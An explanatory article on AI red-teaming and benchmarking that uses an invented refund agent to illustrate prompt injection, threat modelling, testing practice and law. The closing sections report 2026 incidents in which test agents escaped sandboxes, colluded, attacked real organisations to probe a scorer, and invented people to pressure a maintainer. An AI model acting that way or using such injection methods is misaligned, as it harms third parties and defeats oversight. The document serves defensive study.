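# Red-teaming and benchmarking as security practices in AI deployment

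## What red-teaming and benchmarking are

Red-teaming and benchmarking are ways to test an artificial intelligence system for weaknesses. Red-teaming is a structured attack in which people or programs look for ways to make the system fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on every system or version they want to compare. Organisations use both before they release a system and again after they change it. Most recent work concerns large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, and the products that companies build on them.

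Red-teaming is the practice of trying to find ways a system can fail, while benchmarking measures how often known kinds of failure occur under fixed conditions. Red teams can change their approach in response to what the system does, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a key advantage over benchmarks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes the two as complementary. Benchmark scores are easy to compare because the tests stay the same, but they measure notions of harm that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and can reveal harms that nobody had listed, which may then be added to the next benchmark.

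### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop sets up a customer-support agent, meaning a language model connected to software tools that it can operate. The agent reads the shop's support mailbox, looks up orders in a database and issues refunds of up to €100 on its own. Larger claims go to an employee. The shop and all figures about it are invented.

To benchmark the agent, the shop assembles 400 emails: 200 ordinary requests and 200 that use known fraud tricks. After each email, a script checks the payment records for a refund that the order did not justify. The current agent wrongly pays on 12 of the 200 fraudulent emails, and a candidate replacement on 5 (invented figures). This gives the shop a reason to prefer the replacement, at least against these tricks.

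A red-teamer then spends three days testing the replacement, using only an ordinary email account. On the second day she notices that the agent searches the mailbox for earlier messages about an order, so a stranger's message can affect someone else's refund. None of the 400 emails covers this, because nobody at the shop had thought of it. Her discovery proves that the failure exists but doesn't show how often it would occur. If she had found nothing, the shop could not have concluded that the risk was low.

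### Systems, attacks and judges

A developer trained the language model inside the shop's agent and sells access to it. The shop is the deployer, which builds the model into a product and puts the product to use. The target system, the thing under test, includes the model, the shop's instructions for it (the system prompt), the mailbox, the order database, the refund tool, any filters, and the permissions that limit what each part may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a model's weaknesses can affect many products downstream, and that each product can add its own risks, such as exposure of the deployer's data. The developer's test results therefore cover only part of what the shop needs to know.

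A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an attack or limit its effect, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter on incoming text, or the €100 limit. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts new instructions into the text that the model processes. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, for example a customer who tells the agent to disregard the shop's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection a third party plants instructions in material that the system will read, and the victim is often the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case similar to the refund agent's. A scammer emails someone whose software assistant summarises incoming mail, and hidden text in the email makes the assistant display a malicious link. The damage depends on the link, which might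 install malware or steal data.

For the refund agent, the risks are data leakage, such as revealing another customer's address in a reply, and tool misuse, such as refunding the wrong person. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests estimating the potential harm from tool misuse by considering the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. For the shop, this means asking what a fraudster would do if they could issue refunds themselves.

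These concerns match the order of the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which covers systems that can do more than they should. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) adds that recorded incidents of prompt injection are still relatively few. The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about rather than a count of losses.

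A judge must also decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. A rule is enough to identify a wrongful refund, which can be checked against payment records. It is harder to judge whether a reply revealed too much about another customer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models work well as judges on simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

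### Why planted instructions work, and why they work only sometimes

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance, and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how control signals used to share a channel with callers' voices, so people could operate the network by whistling. A 1980s standard fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

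A language model receives its instructions and outside content in the same input. When an email reaches the refund agent, software joins the shop's instructions, the email and the order record into one long text. The model uses all of that text to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next; the software adds a token and the calculation repeats. Nothing in this process reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from text it should treat only as content. Developers can train a model to give priority to the deployer's instructions, and deployers can put markers around outside text. Both measures make a planted instruction less likely to take effect, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore it.

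NIST and Schneier on Security both compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees with them that the flaw comes from mixing data with instructions, but he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix, and he thinks there may never be one. This matters to testers because a repair that stops one message may not remove the weakness. If the shop blocks the exact wording the red-teamer used, an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways.

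An attack can also work once and fail the next time with nothing changed, because of how a model produces text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early on can change the reply, or whether a refund goes out. If a planted message triggered a refund, say, one time in ten, a tester who tried it once would most likely see it fail and might cross it off the list. Testers therefore repeat their attempts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues examined an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times, since one picture of a secretary and a boss can't establish a tendency, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

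### What carries over from older kinds of testing

In penetration testing, security specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. SC Media, a trade publication, describes two sharp differences between this and AI red-teaming. An exploit against ordinary software gives the same result every time, while a model's output varies. Success against a model also means manipulating its output rather than gaining privileges on a machine.

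Both contrasts are overstated. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), points to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce. Microsoft's red team has also gained privileges through AI products. In one operation it used planted instructions to make a system generate a script, then ran the script and extracted private user data. In another it found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, whose well-known type of flaw could let an attacker reach internal resources. A team that attacked only the model would have missed that component. Still, Bullwinkel and colleagues agree with SC Media that conventional flaws are usually reproducible,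 so a tester used to them will have to learn to count how often an attack works.

Spring and Bawa want AI red-teaming treated as one part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and AI TEVV as one part of software TEVV, which engineers have practised for more than four decades. They argue that AI is not unique in combining safety and security risks, in needing tests of validity and reliability, or in being probabilistic, with medical devices, automatic brakes and race conditions as counterexamples. These examples show that older software has had problems of each sort, and they support the advice not to set up a parallel testing process for AI. However, older remedies do not always work for AI. Prompt injection, for example, has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Spring and Bawa do allow for differences in tools and technique.

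*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what AI testers can adopt from cybersecurity: rules of engagement (an agreement on what the testers may do), structured ways of describing an adversary, and procedures for disclosing a flaw to those who must fix it. But they cannot expect a flaw to have one isolated cause and a small correction in the code. Models fail in ways that people do not predict, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Many of their weaknesses have no known fix. For over a decade, for example, researchers have studied images doctored to fool classifiers, with little progress. Cybersecurity has some precedents for this, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general patch. Engineers block the exploits they know about and add further layers of defence against the rest.

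AI red teams and cyber red teams have so far worked mostly apart. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. No cyber paper recorded an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper recorded the preparation or scanning stages that begin a cyber exercise. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies publish little of what their testers do. Some people would keep the professions apart, with separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, because they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the code around it. That seems right for the refund agent, since the fraudster only wants the money. The argument is weaker when nobody is attacking, as when a chatbot answers a distressed user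 badly.

### Where the term came from, and what it covers

Red teams began in war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s. Microsoft set up a team for AI in 2018, which at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws and inputs that cause classifiers to make errors. Red-teaming of language models grew rapidly in 2022. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes early exercises in which DeepMind used language models to attack its model Gopher, Anthropic released a set of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers, and OpenAI brought in subject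 experts for GPT-4. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest exercise up to that time.

The term "red-teaming" has no agreed scope. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and found that they differed in what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what happened to the results, and the threat model. A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what would count as success. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that some red-teaming is for show. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's own team. Majumdar and colleagues want it to begin before anything is built, by asking whether the project needs AI at all. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. ISO/IEC's *Artificial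 intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a technical specification whose scope includes definitions, became a work item in April 2025. OWASP already has a manual with an eight-phase method.

A second NIST document provides a workable division. In a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025) tested applications at three levels. In *model testing*, the application answers a pre-defined set of prompts. This is benchmarking, though NIST's name for it is slightly misleading because the tests covered whole applications, not bare models. In *red teaming*, human testers try to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they might in ordinary life. In one scenario, about television series, plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. The model test consisted of fixed questions about the series *Friends*. Red-teamers tried to extract endings and plot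 twists, while field testers asked about a series until they had what they needed. An application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was free to give. The refund agent can likewise fail by turning down an honest customer, which is a false refusal.

Under this scheme, the shop's 400 emails are model testing, the three days of attack are red-teaming, and a trial with a few dozen real customers would be field testing. Automated attacks are harder to classify, because NIST reserves red-teaming in this pilot for human testers, while its attack taxonomy includes a fully automated form. They are best classified by whether they adapt, so a program that rewrites its attack after each refusal is red-teaming, while one that sends the same list of attacks to every version is running a benchmark.

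One product can score quite differently at each level. NIST published example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. An application that answered questions about television had the opposite order, with 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red-teaming and 4.29 in field testing. These scores don't support a general ranking of the levels, because they are single examples from a pilot and because the testers' own impressions entered the scores for red-teaming and field testing but not for model testing. Annotators also could not always tell whether an application had broken a rule. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases.

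## Deciding what to test, and who tests it

No shop can attack every part of its refund agent in every possible way, so someone has to choose what to test, and that choice limits what the tests can reveal. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Testers who carry lockpicks can examine the doors, but an employee who notices the lockpicks will distrust a tester who tries to talk his way in. If the bank mainly fears con artists, a thorough report on its locks will give it false confidence.

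### From an inventory to a list of tests

Scoping begins with an inventory. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends listing an agent's tools, its data sources, every way outside material can reach it, and its trust boundaries, where less trusted people or material meet more trusted parts of the system. For the refund agent, the inventory covers what it can read, what it can do and whose authority it uses.

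The agent reads new emails, older emails that its search finds, and order records. Anyone who knows the shop's email address can add to what it reads. The agent can answer customers, look up any order, pay small refunds and pass larger claims to an employee. Its authority is easier to overlook. A customer who logs in to the shop's website sees only her own orders, but the agent's database account has access to everyone's. Anyone who steers the agent can therefore use access that the shop never gave them.

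The shop can now write a threat model for each plausible attacker. A dishonest customer, for instance, has an ordinary email account, a genuine order and as many attempts as he likes, but he cannot see the system prompt or the agent's logs. He succeeds if the shop pays him money that the order does not justify. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so an attempt is likely wherever they can write to the system directly. The likelihood of planted instructions depends on whether an attacker can slip text into the material unnoticed. For a support mailbox, that takes one email. The shop might decide to leave out a dishonest employee who can issue refunds without the agent's help. It should record that decision, because OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings too.

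Next, the shop ranks the attackers' goals by harm. OWASP's severity scheme for agents covers how far the agent acts on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A single wrong refund costs the shop at most €100. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, and the customer may be hiding from a violent former partner. Disclosure should therefore rank higher, even if testers rarely manage to cause it. The €100 limit applies to each refund separately, so a fraudster whose program sends 1,000 successful emails overnight would take up to €100,000 (invented figures) unless the shop also caps the daily total.

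The result for the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry point | Attacker | Goal | Worst effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Someone posing as another customer | Learn that customer's address | Physical danger to the customer | Red-teamers try to extract the details of invented customers; a script searches the replies for them |
| Older email found by search | Stranger | Trigger or divert a refund on someone else's order | Many customers' refunds go to the attacker | Send a planted email through the normal mail route of a test copy; check whether the search returns it, then whether the agent acts on it |
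| Refund tool | Anyone who has gained control of the agent | Pay out more than €100 | Loss of everything in the refund account | Send requests straight to the tool, without the model |
| Customer's email | Dishonest customer | Get an unjustified refund | Thousands of refunds of up to €100 | Run the fraud benchmark after every change; red-teamers try longer exchanges |
| Note passed to an employee | Dishonest customer | Win approval for a large false claim | A large loss, possibly repeated | Give employees misleading and urgent test cases |

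The refund tool gets its own test because a model cannot reliably enforce a limit. If the €100 rule is only in the system prompt, a planted instruction may override it. If the tool's own code rejects larger payments, the limit holds whatever the model writes. Sending a request for more than €100 directly to the tool will show whether its code enforces the limit.

The mailbox test has two stages for a similar reason. If the agent ignores a planted message, it may have resisted the instruction, or the search may never have returned the message. OWASP recommends checking the search first so that testers can tell these cases apart. The test of the employees reflects another OWASP suggestion, to find out whether urgency, confusion or tiredness with approvals can make a normally reliable human check fail.

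Testers should also confirm that each safeguard works on ordinary requests before they attack it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an attack defeated the safeguard or the safeguard never worked. They should use the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the shop will use in production, and send their attacks through the whole system, including its filters. They should test long exchanges separately from single messages, since a system that refuses a request in the first message may comply by the tenth. The shop should also write its release criteria before it sees any results, because it might be tempted to lower them afterward.

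### What published lists contribute

The shop can check its table against several public lists of attacks. The OWASP Top 10, a ranking of risks, is a sensible minimum. OWASP recommends applying it to every system that uses a language model, and rating each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, beginning with reconnaissance, and includes case studies. This makes it useful for planning a whole attack, including the preparation that Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red teams. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's objectives, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It can help divide the work. For example,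 an attacker poisons a model's training data before the shop receives the model, while one who plants an email needs only the finished agent.

There are more specialised resources for agents. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, points to OWASP's catalogue of threats to agents and to MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance. Analysts using MAESTRO divide a system into layers, from the underlying model up to groups of agents that work together, and look for threats in each.

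None of these lists contains the shop's business rules. A tester using any of them would know to try indirect prompt injection, but not that this agent searches old messages from strangers before it decides on a refund. OWASP gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot, where quoting a price may be a serious failure because the customer might hold the dealer to it. The same sentence from a general chatbot would do no harm. Lists also tend to cover risks one at a time, whereas the refund agent's weakness comes from combining mailbox searches with refund payments, which are harmless separately. It makes sense to write the threat model first and then check it against the lists for omissions. A team that starts from ten headings and runs one test under each may never consider what is specific to its own system.

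### What a deployer can inherit from the developer

The shop cannot repeat everything the developer did. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that each organisation take responsibility for the tasks for which it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act, or substantially more of these than others in the chain. Their profile is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for developers of the largest models.

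By this rule, the developer should test the properties that the model has in every deployment. These include whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks, how well its refusal training holds up, and how readily it follows planted instructions in general. The shop lacks the specialists to run these tests, and usually the access. It can rely on the developer's results if they cover the same model version and safeguards that the shop uses, and if the developer explains how it attacked the model.

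A developer's figure for prompt injection is still a poor estimate of the shop's risk. Suppose the developer reports that 2% of planted instructions succeeded. Its testers used different tools from the shop's and had no reason to study the shop's mailbox. The figure may help the shop choose between two models, but the shop can't use it to predict how often fraudsters will get a refund. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to consider how a model will behave once others give it tools or build it into an agent. But only the shop can test whether its agent keeps one customer's order apart from another's, whether its refund tool enforces the limit, and how many honest customers the agent turns away.

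Inherited evidence also goes out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that an agent's risk changes when it gets an updated model, more tools or different credentials, and when its environment changes. Barrett and colleagues want developers to repeat red-teaming on the final version of a model because fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, may have introduced new weaknesses. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own emails has the same reason to be cautious about the developer's earlier results.

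### How to divide the effort

An earlier paper by Barrett and several co-authors, *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), describes how to combine cheap and costly tests of models that might help someone prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Open benchmarks cost little, but they must leave out sensitive details, which makes them less accurate. Experts who test a model in private can use those details, but they cost much more. The paper proposes running benchmarks often during development and sending a model to the experts when its score is high. This depends on benchmark scores rising and falling with what the experts find, so the paper also proposes a study to check whether they do.

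In the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues recommend that red teams examine an early version of the model, before further fine-tuning, and then the final one. They also want developers to test after each increase in computing power, data or model size. They quote a guideline from Anthropic that experts will need at least 100 hours with a model to learn its true capabilities in one field. They also repeat a warning from other researchers that shallow red-teaming gives false assurance, and they ask developers to keep track of serious risks that developers cannot yet measure.

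This suits the refund agent better than waiting for a worrying score before red-teaming. A low score on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge is some evidence that the model lacks that knowledge, but a good score on the shop's 400 emails is no evidence about attacks missing from them, such as messages planted in the mailbox. The shop should run its benchmark after every change, even an edit to the system prompt, and call in red-teamers when it changes the model, a tool or a permission. To illustrate with invented figures, a shop with 20 days of red-teaming a year might use eight before the first release and three after each of two large changes, and keep six for new kinds of attack that become public.

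Version 1.1 of the profile left agents for future editions, and Berkeley has since published a separate 55-page profile on them. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley profile for applying a method of managing single models to agents, and for proposing controls that assume the condition they should secure. For example, a shutdown switch gives little protection if the agent can change the rules for using it. The shop can turn this objection into a test by checking, as OWASP suggests, that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs.

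### Who should do the testing

Testers differ in how much of the system they can reach. Those with *query access* can send inputs and read the replies, as a customer could. Those who can test with the *safeguards switched off* can learn what the model would do if an attacker bypassed the safeguards. Those with the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, can retrain the model and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Barrett and colleagues recommend tests of this kind before a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can also retrain the model.

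Deeper evaluations need more access. Query access gives the tester the same access as most outside attackers, so a successful attack is convincing. But when an attack fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped it, and a filter may be easy to evade. The shop could disable the email filter in a test copy of the refund agent and see whether the remaining safeguards stop a bad payment.

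The shop's own employees know the refund rules and can see the prompts, logs and permissions. They may also have built the agent, or work for the manager who promised a launch date. Barrett and colleagues ask for red teams that are separate enough from development to be relatively unbiased. A small company could borrow someone from its fraud department, who will also know more about how customers cheat.

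Contractors bring experience from other systems. OWASP says a team needs skills in both machine learning and offensive security, and few organizations employ people with both. But contractors have to learn the business, they see only what the client shows them, and they may hope for another contract.

Government institutes have no contract to lose, and they can draw on expertise in national security. They focus mainly on advanced models, so a shop cannot expect them to examine its refund agent. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes partnerships with that centre (CAISI) and with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft plans to work with CAISI and NIST to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. An institute that designs tests with a company is less independent of it than a regulator would be, but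 it may gain access that the company would not give an outsider.

Outside researchers can choose their own questions, but they often have only query access and may worry that a company will take action against them. Barrett and colleagues recommend bounties for people who report flaws and a safe harbour, which is a promise to protect researchers who test in good faith.

Microsoft has tried to bring more of these people in through its External Red Team Alliance, which it announced in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. Its red team has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its exercises. The gifts support independent research and come without conditions,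 so the laboratories do not have to test a particular product or produce results that suit Microsoft's products. The only gift with a public figure is small, at $25,000 to NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). The specialists will test particular products, but the announcement does not specify how much access they will have or whether they may publish what they find.

### Choosing a vendor

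A company hiring testers may struggle to tell which ones can do more than send a standard set of jailbreaks. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is a guide to telling them apart, and Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its recommendations. A good vendor runs reproducible attacks that span several messages, designs tests for the client's system that turn up new weaknesses, has a person verify severe findings, and explains what each failure would mean for the business. Buyers should be wary of vendors who pass off stock jailbreaks as original work, promise complete coverage, or examine only the text an agent produces and ignore its actions.

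The guide also covers severity scoring and data handling. A vendor should be able to explain how it calculates severity, and should log each attack in enough detail for someone to replay every step. The buyer should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether it passes them to another company's model. This matters for the refund agent because a realistic test may expose customers' emails. The shop could also describe its mailbox to each vendor and ask how it would attack it. A vendor that replies only with the size of its prompt collection has probably not understood the system.

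The German testing firm usd AG reviewed the guide in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It found the advice solid but objected to the division between simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that use tools. A supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions through other software. A buyer could easily mistake the refund agent, for example, for an ordinary support chatbot and ask for too little testing.

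The firm also thinks that the guide emphasizes automated tools too much and the websites, interfaces and permissions around a model too little. usd AG sells tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing automation, and the guide does require people to verify severe findings. Its point about the surrounding software is stronger and agrees with OWASP's own testing instructions, which recommend combining AI red-teaming with conventional security tests. The firm adds that German-speaking buyers would call most of these services penetration tests. Buyers should therefore compare offers by what the vendor will attack, whatever the service is called.

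### What the law requires in late 2026

Few laws require anyone to red-team an AI system, and those that do mostly apply to developers of the most capable models. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, in effect since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. A business does not take on this duty merely by using such a model.

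These developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes its chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must still meet Article 55 and show their compliance by other means.

The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to test them before putting them on the market. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes financial ones such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance, but it does not include refunds for online orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security,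 goes further than the Act and classes agents that execute financial transactions as high-risk, which would include the refund agent.

Three US states have passed laws about developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, but neither state requires an independent audit. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts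 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, applies to developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under its audit rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Any company that hires red-teamers could put the same payment rule in its contract. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

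Under the bill, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks, which are the developer's published procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to attack the model, so a developer could pass the audit with a model that is easy to jailbreak. A shop should therefore not accept an audit report in place of test results.

US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that this has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss the risks of agents using the same terms.

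NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk, is voluntary, but writers often describe it as binding. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, for example, states that the profile "mandates" automated red-team audits and a calculation of risks before deployment. *Agentic AI Security* more accurately calls it a reference. A company may still have to follow the profile if a contract with a customer requires it.

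None of these AI laws therefore requires the shop to red-team its agent, but older law still applies. If the shop operates in the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to have a process, appropriate to the risk, for regularly testing the measures that protect personal data. For an agent that can read every customer's order, those measures include its permissions and filters.

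## Keeping the test from causing harm

A red-teamer who attacks the refund agent sends fraudulent emails, asks for strangers' addresses and tries to move money. If the agent is still connected to the shop's real payment account and order database, a successful attack pays out real money or reveals a real customer's address.

Tests are more dangerous when the attacker is an AI agent. To find out how much a model could help a criminal hacker, testers tell it to break into a system, give it tools, and often switch off the commercial version's filters. In 2026, agents in such tests attacked real organisations.

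### The Hugging Face breach

The largest incident occurred during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

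*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days unpaid, though they accepted free use of its models. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, because the agents expected it to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

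Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside its systems led OpenAI to investigate. A day later, it connected the two cases and told Hugging Face.

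Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several earlier signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

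Since then, OpenAI has tightened network isolation and now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in tool-using tests of its most capable models. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so it may work less well on a different one.

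### One test environment, several companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents occurred in April. All six runs involved an environment from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

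In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. The model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Because this model was the newest of the three, Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

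Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It plans continuous monitoring of test transcripts and closer checks on its vendors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training.

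Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a real company became a target during a test. In the test scenario, a model helps a malicious employee break into a database at a fictional firm. Irregular usually checks that the names it uses for such firms don't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known real domain, and models from several of its customers attacked that domain. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website after the same kind of mix-up, and that Irregular had notified OpenAI on 29 July. Meta's models also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

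Irregular disabled the evaluation and says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at that rate, incidents could add up, because the company runs thousands of simulations before a single model's release. At one in 10,000, 100,000 runs would produce about ten incidents. Irregular has not published a total, and The Record reports that security experts have criticised this and other omissions.

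### An open connection at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

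Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs in total. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents picked up accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. The count therefore doesn't show that the model does this a fifth of the time.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and will require testers to justify internet access each time.

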